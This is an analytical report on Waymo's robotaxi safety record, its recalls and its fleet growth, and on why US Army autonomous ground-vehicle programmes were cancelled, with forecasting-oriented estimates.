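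| Type of crash, to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
| Any injury reported | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% |

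Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance can't explain the gap. Even if Waymo was lucky, its true average over that distance is probably no more than about nine, which is still 85% below the human figure.

For its benchmark, Waymo starts with police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the places where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which someone was hurt, regardless of fault. These choices are sensible, and crash rates vary so much between places that a national average would be misleading.

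Some of the remaining choices may favour Waymo. Human drivers don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% go unreported and raises the human injury-crash rate accordingly. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, where missing reports would make human drivers look safer than they are.

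The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo cites a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re that partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those of people driving recent models. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

The data provide little information about places Waymo has avoided. Its main cities get hardly any snow, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Results from these cities can't be applied to a car that is supposed to drive anywhere.

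Waymo has an interest in how these comparisons turn out, so outside checks are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026, titled *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies met that standard.

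Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same areas and years. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. Counting all reportable crashes, they had 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

*Rise of the machines*, the study behind these results, also separates the crashes by who hit whom. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The smaller reduction in being rear-ended helps explain why almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, since a car has limited control over whether the driver behind hits it.

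The researchers had to decide from short written accounts which crashes counted, and they warn that this method can't continue as fleets grow. They also couldn't calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox, because only Waymo published its driverless mileage. The evidence that Waymo is safer than the average driver in its own cities is strong, but it doesn't show how safe driverless cars are in general.

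### Failures that appeared at scale

A large fleet encounters rare situations regularly. In spring 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving almost 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would encounter a hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles about every two and a half weeks. As a fleet drives more miles, newspapers can report more failures each year even while the rate per mile falls.

But the best-documented failures involved school buses, which stop on American streets every weekday. Drivers must wait while the red lights flash and the stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for buses and then driving past them while these signals were still on.

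The cause was a change to software that had previously worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way.

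Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. It sent corrected software to the fleet between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The problem recurred in January 2026, after the correction, when the mistaken remote advice mentioned earlier led a car to pass a school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which five human drivers also passed. The car drove on only after the remote assistant told it that this was not a school bus with active signals.

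In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into school-bus violations by 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March. Later changes may have worked, but fewer school buses run in summer.

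These incidents expose a weakness in the long-tail model, in which engineers deal with each hazard only once. A new release can bring back a problem that an earlier one had solved and spread it to every car in the fleet at nearly the same time, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects one car.

Other failures happened in harder driving conditions. NHTSA (2026) announced a recall because Waymo's software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Another recall followed at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones. It covered more than 3,800 vehicles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026). Waymo first responded to both problems by restricting where or when its cars could drive. It tightened its weather limits to address the flooding problem and, according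 to NHTSA, limited freeway driving until it could update the software.

Most of these failures would not change Waymo's crash statistics. An illegal pass that hurts nobody does not count as a crash, and the benchmark leaves out freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened. NHTSA is also investigating a crash that does count, in which a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026 (NHTSA 2026). A low average injury rate would not rule out a specific defect in how the cars behave near children, so regulators have good reason to look at individual failures as well as averages.

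### What learned driving and simulation changed

In 2021 Jain and colleagues, engineers at Lyft's self-driving unit, asked why the technology always seemed to be five years away. They blamed the way the industry built and tested its software, which they said could not cover the long tail of rare driving situations at a reasonable cost.

By then most companies used machine learning to recognise objects and predict their movements. But engineers still wrote the rules for planning, usually as a formula that scored each possible path for safety, comfort and obedience to traffic law. They had to add terms to the formula for every new kind of situation, and adjusting it for a new city could take person-years.

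Testing was also slow. Engineers could wait days or weeks to find out on the road whether a change had worked, and they could never repeat a situation exactly. Replaying recorded drives was quicker but often misleading, because the other cars in a recording couldn't react to what the software did. If the new software drove more slowly than the original car had, the recorded car behind would run into it.

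Jain and colleagues proposed replacing the hand-written parts with a system that learned from examples of human driving. It would practise in a simulator learned from recorded drives, so that the simulated road users reacted to the car. Practice matters because a system that only copies human drivers can make a small mistake, end up in a position no human driver got into, and then make a larger mistake. Their proposal also called for hundreds of millions of miles of recordings, which they thought companies could afford to collect only with cheap sensors such as cameras.

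The industry later moved in the same direction by shifting to end-to-end driving, and Waymo's results in new cities suggest that driving skill now transfers better than the 2021 argument implied. Waymo reports 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta after only 8.6 million miles, compared with 71% fewer in Phoenix, its oldest market. If its cars had needed to learn each city's hazards from scratch, we would expect worse results in Atlanta than in Phoenix. These figures can't isolate the effect of learned planning, because Waymo also changed its sensors, maps and operations.

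The prediction about cheap sensors has held up less well so far. Waymo, which has by far the strongest safety record, kept its lidar, radar and detailed maps. Tesla's unsupervised taxis show that a driverless service can run on cameras and learned driving, but there is not yet enough evidence that the service is as safe as Waymo's. Tesla had counted 3.3 million unsupervised miles by late October. Under the zero-failure rule, that is too few to show that its rate of reported injuries is as low as that of human drivers, even if there had been no injuries.

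Simulation speeds up the search for failures more than it speeds up the proof. A car's overall failure rate is the sum, over every kind of situation, of how often the situation occurs times how often the car fails in it:

failure rate = r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + r₃q₃ + …

Here r is how often a situation occurs per mile, and q is the chance that the car fails when it occurs. Engineers can simulate a known situation a million times, with small variations, and reduce q without waiting for the situation to occur on the road. They still need real roads to estimate r, and they can't simulate a kind of situation that nobody has thought of or recorded.

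Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how the company's software would have driven in place of the humans involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The simulations provided useful evidence about deaths long before the fleet could have collected it on the road. But they were based on crashes that humans had caused, so they would not have included failures such as a driverless car pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it.

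A simulator also has to be accurate, and checking that takes real driving. Jain and colleagues left open how to measure a simulator's performance, how to estimate the probability of a situation and how to detect one that a car has never encountered. Whatever tests Waymo ran before the August 2025 release did not catch its school-bus defect, which was discovered after the cars were already on the road.

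## Why were military vehicle programmes changed or cancelled before fielding?

Waymo had to show that its cars were reliable enough to carry the public, but the US Army stopped work on most of its self-driving vehicles before they reached that stage. It ended or restarted three large efforts between 2009 and 2025, and officials did not give poor driving software as the main reason in any of them.

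### From a requirement to a vehicle

A requirement is an official statement of what troops need equipment to do. According to GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012), a development effort generally becomes a formal programme only after the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, or someone acting for it, validates its requirement.

Engineers then have to show that the technology is mature enough to build on. A preliminary design review checks that the design is ready for detailed work, and a critical design review checks that it is stable and that a factory could produce it. The programme then moves through prototypes, tests by people independent of the contractor, a decision to start production, and delivery to a first unit. Congress has to fund it throughout.

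A forecast that the technology will work covers only part of this path. Let R mean that the requirement wins approval, T that the technology works, I that the parts work together in one vehicle, B that the Army can afford it, and W that the Army still wants it at the end. Then

P(fielded) = P(R) × P(T | R) × P(I | R, T) × P(B | R, T, I) × P(W | R, T, I, B).

If the technology has a 90% chance of working and each of the other four steps has an 80% chance of succeeding, the vehicle has about a 37% chance of reaching soldiers, while a forecaster who looked only at the technology would have said 90%.

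The military can buy equipment for urgent needs through a faster process. Officials confirm that commanders need something, find the money and buy a machine that is nearly ready, sometimes within 24 months. Bomb-disposal robots reached soldiers similarly quickly during the Iraq war, but the vehicles that were supposed to drive themselves went through the slower process.

### Future Combat Systems

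The Army's largest attempt began with a wish to move forces faster by air. In October 1999 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, said he wanted to be able to put a combat brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. The Army soon decided the new vehicles had to fit in a C-130 transport aircraft and weigh less than 20 tons, less than a third of an Abrams tank's weight.

A vehicle that light cannot carry heavy armour, so the Army planned to protect its crews with information. Sensors and robots would find the enemy first, and the whole design depended on a radio network to share what they found with everyone else.

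The C-130 entered the plans through war games in the late 1990s, when planners used it as a stand-in for a heavy-lift helicopter that did not yet exist. The Army later dropped long-term funding for the helicopter but kept the C-130 requirement.

Development began in May 2003. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) describes 14 weapon systems linked by the network, including crewed vehicles, small drones, an armed ground robot and a robotic carrier called MULE. The Army had not fully defined what each system would do or how they would interact, but it planned to equip 15 brigades, about a third of its active force at the time, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010).

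| | 2003 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total cost, in 2009 dollars | $89.8 billion | $159.3 billion |
| Time from start of development to first unit ready | 7 years 6 months | 12 years 3 months |
| Lines of software | 34 million | Over 114 million |
| Weight of the crewed vehicles | 19 tons | 29 tons |
| Critical technologies at TRL 6 or above | 10 of 52 | 40 of 44 |
| Year the Army expected all of them to reach TRL 6 | 2006 | 2009 |

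The technology came closest to its forecast. A prediction in 2003 that the critical technologies would reach TRL 6 by 2006 would have been off by roughly three years, since the Army rated all but four of them at TRL 6 or higher by January 2009. Those ratings were somewhat generous, because the Army had removed some technologies from the list and independent reviewers had yet to confirm 13 of the others. Even so, this would have been a moderate error, while a prediction that the brigades would have their vehicles by late 2010 would have been completely wrong.

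TRL 6 was also a low standard. Under Pentagon policy, the preferred level for starting development was TRL 7, a prototype in its final form working in a realistic environment. In 2009 only three technologies had reached TRL 7.

The network was much further from ready. Tests had used 30 radios, while a brigade might need as many as 5,000. Performance in this type of mobile network drops as more radios join, so success with 30 was weak evidence that the network would work for a brigade. Two other programmes were developing the radios, and both were late. For several years their managers restricted their engineers' contact with colleagues on Future Combat Systems because they worried that news of technical trouble would spread. By late 2008, Army officials thought the radios would not fully meet the needs of Future Combat Systems until 2017 or 2018, about two years after the first brigade was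 due.

The ground robots had problems unrelated to autonomy. A review in December 2007 found that the MULE was too heavy, and the Army took about ten months to settle the matter. A small robot that was supposed to run for six hours between battery changes ran for 5.4 hours at most. Either problem could have delayed a vehicle even if it drove itself perfectly.

In *Defense Acquisitions*, Senate testimony on behalf of GAO, Francis (2009) blamed late and changing requirements for much of the trouble with software. A 2006 GAO report, also titled *Defense Acquisitions*, counted about 11,500 requirements for how the systems should work together, when the requirements for each system were still unsettled.

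The Army also held on to some requirements for too long. Even after the vehicles outgrew the C-130 and the Army gave up on using it as their main transport, the crews' safety still depended on light armour and good information. Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan showed how weak that protection was, because no sensor network of the time could reliably warn a crew about a bomb buried under the road.

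When Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, proposed cancelling the vehicles in April 2009, he said a central reason was that their designs did not adequately reflect the lessons of fighting insurgents at close quarters. He also objected to how the contract paid its managers. The Pentagon cancelled the programme that June, after six years and about $18 billion. By then the Army had spent about 60% of the development money but had reached only the preliminary design stage.

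Delay probably made cancellation more likely, since a longer programme has to survive more budgets, wars and changes of leadership. If a programme has a 10% chance of cancellation each year, its chance of surviving a schedule of 7.5 years is 0.9^7.5, or about 45%. Stretching the schedule to 12.25 years lowers that to about 27%, even if the annual risk stays the same.

Work on some of the equipment continued after the programme ended. In December 2009 the Pentagon approved limited production of a small ground robot, radios and sensors, although it acknowledged that they were immature and unreliable. The Army ended work on the MULE's transport and mine-clearing versions.

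### The Autonomous Navigation System

The self-driving equipment for these vehicles was a separate product, the Autonomous Navigation System. General Dynamics Robotic Systems began developing it in 2003 for up to 13 types of vehicle, crewed and unmanned. It combined sensors, computers and software so that a vehicle could follow a road, another vehicle or a walking soldier.

After the Pentagon cancelled the first set of vehicles, the Army reassigned the system to the Multi-Mission Unmanned Ground Vehicle, which had not yet been developed. Its planned jobs included dealing with roadside bombs. In 2011 the Army cancelled both the system and the vehicle.

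GAO found that the engineers had made considerable progress, with about 90% of the hardware and 75% of the software complete. The company had demonstrated the system on nine vehicles, which avoided obstacles and followed a leader over varied terrain. It had not demonstrated the system on a Future Combat Systems vehicle because none was available.

The software was further from success than "75% complete" suggests. The company was writing it in three phases, each adding more autonomy, and had only started the third. Driving at the higher speeds the Army required and following a soldier on foot without endangering him, two of the system's hardest tasks, were still unfinished. No independent tester had tried the system, and the demonstrations don't show whether the finished version would have worked.

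In 2011 an Army panel of robotics experts spent ten days comparing the system with six others, including Google's driverless car. It concluded that the system offered nothing unique in basic navigation and that, without a requirement for it, the Army could not justify further investment. But the panel ran no field trials and did not use test reports. The comparison also favoured the rivals, because the commercial systems had driven almost entirely on paved roads, while the Army's had been built for rough ground and combat.

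Price does not explain the decision well. The Army expected each system to cost about $250,000, compared with more than $300,000 for two Marine Corps systems and $150,000 for Google's. Some of the expense came from obsolete requirements. After Future Combat Systems was cancelled, the company still had orders to design for it, so it had to protect the electronics against electromagnetic interference and add sensors that let a vehicle reverse as fast as it drove forwards.

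The Army expected to free about $2.5 billion over five years by stopping, though that figure includes the vehicle as well as the navigation system. It turned down the company's offer to finish the work already under way for $35 million in 2012.

The vehicle was probably cancelled because the Army had no validated requirement for it. GAO attributes the cancellation at least partly to changing priorities among the vehicle's future users, which kept the Army from getting a requirement validated. In November 2009 the Pentagon began drafting a basic document on what it needed from unmanned systems, and in August 2012 officials still could not say when they would finish it.

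Commanders had also asked through the urgent route for a robot to deal with roadside bombs. Officials ranked the request below other needs, partly because the sensors for finding bombs were not mature. Better driving software would not have solved that problem, because the robot would still have needed to detect the bombs.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army tried again in 2019 with robots that would scout ahead of crewed fighting vehicles and guard their flanks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes the original plan for three sizes. The Light, at up to 10 tons, was meant to be cheap enough to lose in battle. The Medium, at 10 to 20 tons, was supposed to be tougher. The Heavy, at 20 to 30 tons, had to survive as well as a crewed vehicle and be able to destroy any enemy armour. Soldiers in nearby vehicles would control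 the robots, and the Army hoped that better software would eventually let one soldier control several.

The plan shrank over the next five years. In 2023 the Army chose to focus on the Light vehicle and postpone the Medium. By March 2024 it had replaced all three versions with a single vehicle on a common chassis. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that four companies shared $24.7 million to build two prototypes each. The Army planned to decide on production in fiscal year 2027 and equip a first unit in 2028.

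This time there was direct evidence that autonomy was a problem. After a test of off-road driving software in June 2024, an official said "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service cited another official who said the robots needed "a lot of intervention" from soldiers. The Service asked why the Army was about to choose a single supplier while such a large problem remained unsolved.

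Companies also complained that they could not see how the robot's parts would fit together, because the Army was buying the vehicle, weapons, radios and software separately. Army officials replied that buying a complete robot from one company might tie them to the wrong design. They admitted that the driving software the Army had developed itself, the Robotic Technology Kernel, was not good enough yet.

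The competition itself ran only slightly late, which would have reassured anyone judging the programme by its milestones. *Army opens competition for Robotic Combat Vehicle Prototypes* (John, 2023) gave the last quarter of 2024 as the expected date for choosing a winner. By early March 2025, companies in the industry had heard that Textron had won, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*.

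But the Army never signed the contract. At about the same time, its leaders put the robot on a list of cuts meant to move 8% of the budget to higher priorities. On 1 May 2025 Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, told staff that development would stop. An Army official said the Army didn't want to pick a single company and pay "almost $3 million per copy".

Some senators disputed that the Army had stopped needing the vehicle. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the decision "a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. Minadeo (2025) reported in *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year* that another Senate committee had set aside $19 million for six of them. That is about $3.2 million each, close to the price the Army had refused.

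In August 2025 the Army asked industry for a cheaper vehicle, the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle. Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025) reports a price cap of $650,000, less than a quarter of what the cancelled vehicle would have cost. The Army wanted it to carry about a tonne, travel 225 km and reach 40 km/h off road.

That is the same off-road speed that the National Research Council's committee wanted from the Donkey in 2002, but the Army no longer required the robot to reach it on its own. Soldiers had to be able to drive the new vehicle remotely, and its autonomy software had to follow a leader, travel between set points and stand guard. This was far less than the tactical independence once planned for the Wingman.

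The Army also gave up its own driving software, as its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, confirmed in December 2025 in Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts*. He wanted to replace one general system with separate products for tasks such as scouting and breaching obstacles, because some companies were good at driving off road and others at driving on roads.

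No contract for the cheaper vehicle seems to have followed by December 2026, though other parts of the US military have kept buying and testing. Seck (2026), in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*, reports that the Marine Corps ordered about a dozen vehicles from Overland AI in June, for delivery in about nine months. If the $20 million covers only the vehicles, each costs roughly $1.7 million, well above the Army's cap. The company's chief executive said the technology was mature and called the order the first production contract the US military had given to a ground autonomy company as the main contractor. He has an interest in saying so, but a production order is better evidence of maturity than another prototype.

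The Pentagon as a whole was still at an earlier stage. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) describes plans for a joint demonstration in North Dakota in mid-October, where soldiers would try out robots for scouting, supply, bomb disposal and evacuating casualties. Companies that did well could then be invited to propose prototypes. Seven years after the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme began, the military was again looking for prototypes, although it now had many more companies to choose from and could learn from Ukraine's experience.

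### Trucks that follow a leader

The Army's driverless supply trucks had an easier task because a person drives the first truck and the others follow it. In the 2011 comparison, the navigation system and four of its six rivals could already follow another vehicle.

After more than a decade of development, the trucks had still not been used in combat, and the Army disliked their projected cost. In December 2025 Miller said the programme was continuing under a new office. A programme can therefore survive for years without delivering what forecasters expected.

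The trucks are also the best evidence that the difficulty of autonomy was not the only cause of the Army's delays, since engineers could already make one vehicle follow another by 2011. The remaining work was to make the equipment affordable, fit it to the Army's trucks and persuade units to rely on it.

### Sorting the causes

| Programme | Autonomy | Integration | Cost | What the Army wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
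| Future Combat Systems | Unfinished, but not an official reason | Network tested at a tiny fraction of full size | Estimate rose by 77% | Better protection after Iraq and Afghanistan |
| Autonomous Navigation System | Worked at moderate speeds; hardest software unfinished | Never had the vehicle it was meant for | Similar to rivals | No validated requirement |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle | Needed frequent help off road | Army bought the parts separately | Almost $3 million each | Three sizes, then one, then a cheaper vehicle |
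| Leader-follower trucks | Worked in long trials | Little public evidence | Army unhappy with projections | Still wanted in December 2025 |

The main cause differed between programmes. Future Combat Systems suffered most from poor integration and from a war that undermined its basic idea. The navigation system was left without a vehicle and later without a use. The Robotic Combat Vehicle cost more than the Army would pay.

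These causes are hard to separate, because weak autonomy can look like a problem of cost or demand. A price of $3 million per Robotic Combat Vehicle might have seemed reasonable if one soldier could have controlled five of them, but it is hard to justify if each one needs its own operator and frequent rescue. Officials can then truthfully say they cancelled the vehicle over its cost, even though better software might have saved it.

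Changing requirements can also be a sensible response to new information. The Army was right to want more armour once roadside bombs were killing its soldiers, and Ukraine's use of cheap robots gave it good reason to question an expensive one. Forecasters can't predict each change, but they can expect at least one in a programme that lasts ten years or more.

### What a cancellation is evidence of

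Stopping a bad programme can be good management. Francis told the Senate that Future Combat Systems could not succeed within any reasonable limits of time, money or engineering, so continuing it would have been worse. Someone could therefore argue that these decisions are not evidence about the technology.

The Army also cancels crewed vehicles. On the day Dean announced the end of the Robotic Combat Vehicle, the Army stopped production of a new light tank, the M10 Booker, because it turned out too heavy. Breaking Defense (2026) counts the Army's current plan to replace the Bradley, a crewed troop carrier, as its seventh attempt. Given this record, the Army would probably have struggled to field a robotic vehicle, however well it drove.

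This argument is mostly right but goes too far, because programmes with poor technology are presumably more likely to be cancelled. Suppose an army cancels half of the programmes whose autonomy works and 80% of those whose autonomy doesn't. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that a programme's autonomy is inadequate should raise it to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%, after hearing that the programme was cancelled. That increase is small, and a test report would be much stronger evidence.

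How to score a cancellation depends on the forecast. A forecast that soldiers would have a vehicle by a certain date failed if they didn't have it by then, whether the cause was software, money or a change of mind. Cancellation leaves a forecast unresolved if it was only about what the technology could do. By 2011 the navigation system could avoid obstacles and follow a leader at moderate speed, but nobody found out whether it could do more.

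A forecaster's averages have to include cancelled programmes, as well as companies that quit. Suppose an army starts ten programmes, fields four of them an average of three years late, and cancels six. The three-year average describes only the four that were fielded. For a new programme, it matters more that only four in ten were fielded at all. Assuming that the other six would also have been three years late is probably too optimistic, because the slowest and most troubled programmes are the most likely to be cut.

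Restarts can distort the count in the other direction. The navigation system began as part of Future Combat Systems, so their two cancellations are not independent failures. The cheaper robot of 2025 is meant to fill much the same need as the Robotic Combat Vehicle, so a forecaster who treats it as a new programme will understate the delay. The 2024 plan to equip a first unit in fiscal year 2028 has already failed for the vehicle it described, but the broader forecast that some Army unit will have a robotic combat vehicle remains open until the end of September 2028.

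## Once cars could drive without a driver, what limited how fast they spread?

Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in October 2020, and six years later it had only about 4,500 of them. Unlike the US Army, Waymo had a vehicle that worked, an owner willing to keep paying and customers who wanted to ride. The remaining explanations for the slow spread are the other things a taxi service needs and the kinds of driving that Waymo's cars still handle badly.

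### What a driver does besides driving

Human ride-hailing drivers usually supply their own cars, insure, refuel and clean them, and park them at home overnight. A company that runs driverless cars has to arrange and pay for all of this itself.

The first limit was the cost of the car's equipment. The World Economic Forum estimates that equipping a private car for Level 3 driving costs $7,000 to $10,000, and that Level 4 costs nearly the same. A robotaxi's equipment probably costs more, because companies build far fewer robotaxis and most use expensive sensors such as lidar.

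Each new city needs a map and a period of testing. Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The company also needs depots with chargers, workshops and fast data connections. People there still have to vacuum the cars and plug them in (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Insurers have little data for setting a price, and regulators may want to approve each new area.

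| Cost recurs with | Main items |
|---|---|
| Each city | Mapping, local testing, permits, depots, chargers, local managers |
| Each vehicle | Car, sensors, computer, insurance, parking space |
| Each mile | Electricity, tyres, repairs, remote assistance |
| Each ride | Cleaning, customer support, card fees |

Software development is a further cost that the whole company shares. Let F be the yearly spending on software and head office, m the number of cities, c the fixed yearly cost of one city, v the yearly cost of one car, u the rides that car gives in a year, k the cost of the ride itself, including its miles, and R the company's total rides in a year. Then

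cost per ride = (F + mc)/R + v/u + k.

More riders in an existing city reduce the first term. A new city raises m immediately but R only later, so expanding can increase a company's loss on each ride.

### Waymo's growth since 2020

Waymo publishes its ride totals irregularly and in round numbers. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total, which was therefore below 5 million, or under about 96,000 a week on average. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, lists the later milestones.

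| When | Paid rides a week | Vehicles | Metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | — | — | 1 |
| 2024 | Under 96,000 on average | 672 in June | 3 |
| Spring 2025 | 250,000 | About 1,500 | 4 |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | About 3,000 | 6 |
| Spring 2026 | 500,000 | About 3,800 | 11 |
| November 2026 | Over 500,000 | 4,488 | 15 |

Several of the vehicle counts come from safety recalls, in which a company must state how many vehicles have the defect. These counts can miss part of the fleet. According to NHTSA, the mid-2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles left out cars that could not drive on freeways without a driver. The November figure is a better measure of fleet size because it covers every driverless vehicle Waymo has, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It is also consistent with the rounded figure of 4,000 that *Waymo plans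 to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gave a month earlier.

Sources differ on how many areas Waymo operates in. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13, while Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 in the same week. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, lists 14 regions and gets 15 by counting San José separately from San Francisco. The sources seem to disagree about where to draw the boundaries between areas, not about where the cars drive.

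Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month is much too high. He started from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and scaled up by fleet size. But the state data that Hubbard reports show only 1.53 million rides in all of California in September 2026, a record month, so Herger's 1.4 million was probably for the whole state.

His fleet figures still allow a better estimate. San Francisco and Los Angeles had at least 2,100 of Waymo's roughly 3,800 cars in September, or 55%. Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California. If its cars in other states were equally busy, the national total would be 357,000 / 0.55, or about 650,000. Cars in newer cities are probably less busy, so the true figure is likely somewhat lower. FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000 from miles and vehicles. The calculations below use 600,000, or about 20 rides per car per day.

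### Why a million rides a week was out of reach

In May 2026 Waymo was aiming for more than a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to the Miami Herald. To judge that target, we can calculate how long each measure of the service takes to double:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(end value / start value).

| Measure | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rides a week | 250,000 in April 2025 | 500,000 in late March 2026 | 11 months |
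| Paid rides a week | 500,000 in late March 2026 | About 600,000 in November 2026 | About 30 months |
| California rides | September 2025 | 50% more in September 2026 | 20 months |
| Vehicles | 3,067 in December 2025 | 4,488 in November 2026 | 20 months |
| Driverless miles a week | 3.9 million in spring 2026 | 6 million in late November 2026 | 10 months |

In March, Waymo's target was ambitious but reasonable. The company had nine months to double its weekly rides, and the previous doubling had taken eleven. At that pace it would have fallen short, reaching about 880,000 rides a week by the end of December.

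Growth then slowed sharply. Alphabet gave no weekly ride figure with its results in July or October, and in mid-November a Waymo spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million". Even if Waymo was providing 600,000 rides a week by then, it would have had to grow by two-thirds in six weeks to reach the target of one million, which is now out of reach.

The shortage of cars alone would have made the goal of a million rides a week very hard to reach. At 20 rides per car per day, it would take about 7,100 cars. Stumpf reports that Waymo wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have been enough. But the company had 4,488 in late November and had added only about 1,400 in the previous eleven months. Hyundai vehicles were due to join the fleet in December, but Waymo was unlikely to add the roughly 3,500 cars it needed to reach 8,000.

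Waymo also wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. To get there from 4,000 in 14 months, its fleet would have to double about every six months, more than three times as fast as over the past year. Hyundai plans to build tens of thousands of these taxis, so the target may be possible, but a forecaster should treat it as a plan, particularly given Waymo's 2018 announcements about Jaguars and Chrysler minivans.

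### Cars without passengers

Waymo's miles have grown much faster than its rides. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the second quarter, while rides fell by 3% to 4.08 million. One reason is that the share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%.

Rides in that quarter averaged 4.25 miles, but the fleet drove 8.2 miles for each one. That was 1.92 miles of driving for every mile with a passenger, up from 1.70 in the previous quarter. Even if each mile of driving cost no more than before, carrying a passenger one mile cost about 13% more.

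Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand over a weak summer, or that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new areas. Waymo had also stopped using freeways in the spring and returned to them gradually from the end of July, which may have left cars in the wrong places. All three explanations could be true. Weak demand would worry investors most, because buying more cars does not help a company that lacks riders for the ones it has.

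Weekly rides in September were 24% above the average for July and August, but California's weekly total was still only 8% above its April peak.

### How much work the remote staff do

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time when it had 3,000 cars. The company would not tell Senator Markey how often they stepped in, but California's regulator collects some of that data. In the third quarter, the remote team helped during 161,824 stops, or about four for every 100 rides.

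The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter. If it holds in other states, a fleet driving 6 million miles a week would make about 29,400 such stops a week, or 175 an hour. If 70 people shared the work, each would handle one stop every 24 minutes. A person could manage that comfortably unless the stops were long, but many cars may need help at once during a storm or a large road closure.

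What remote staff do matters as much as how many there are. Stumpf writes that Waymo needs staff to steer stuck cars remotely, but Waymo says it has never done this. Its staff give the cars advice instead, which is light enough work for one person to cover 43 cars.

Remote help is also fairly cheap per ride. Suppose one assistant costs $30 an hour, including overheads. Staffing that position day and night costs $720 a day. Forty-three cars giving 20 rides each provide 860 rides a day, so remote help costs about 84 cents a ride. A human driver who earns $20 an hour and completes two trips an hour costs $10 a ride. The wages are assumptions, but remote help would still be much cheaper if the assistant cost twice as much.

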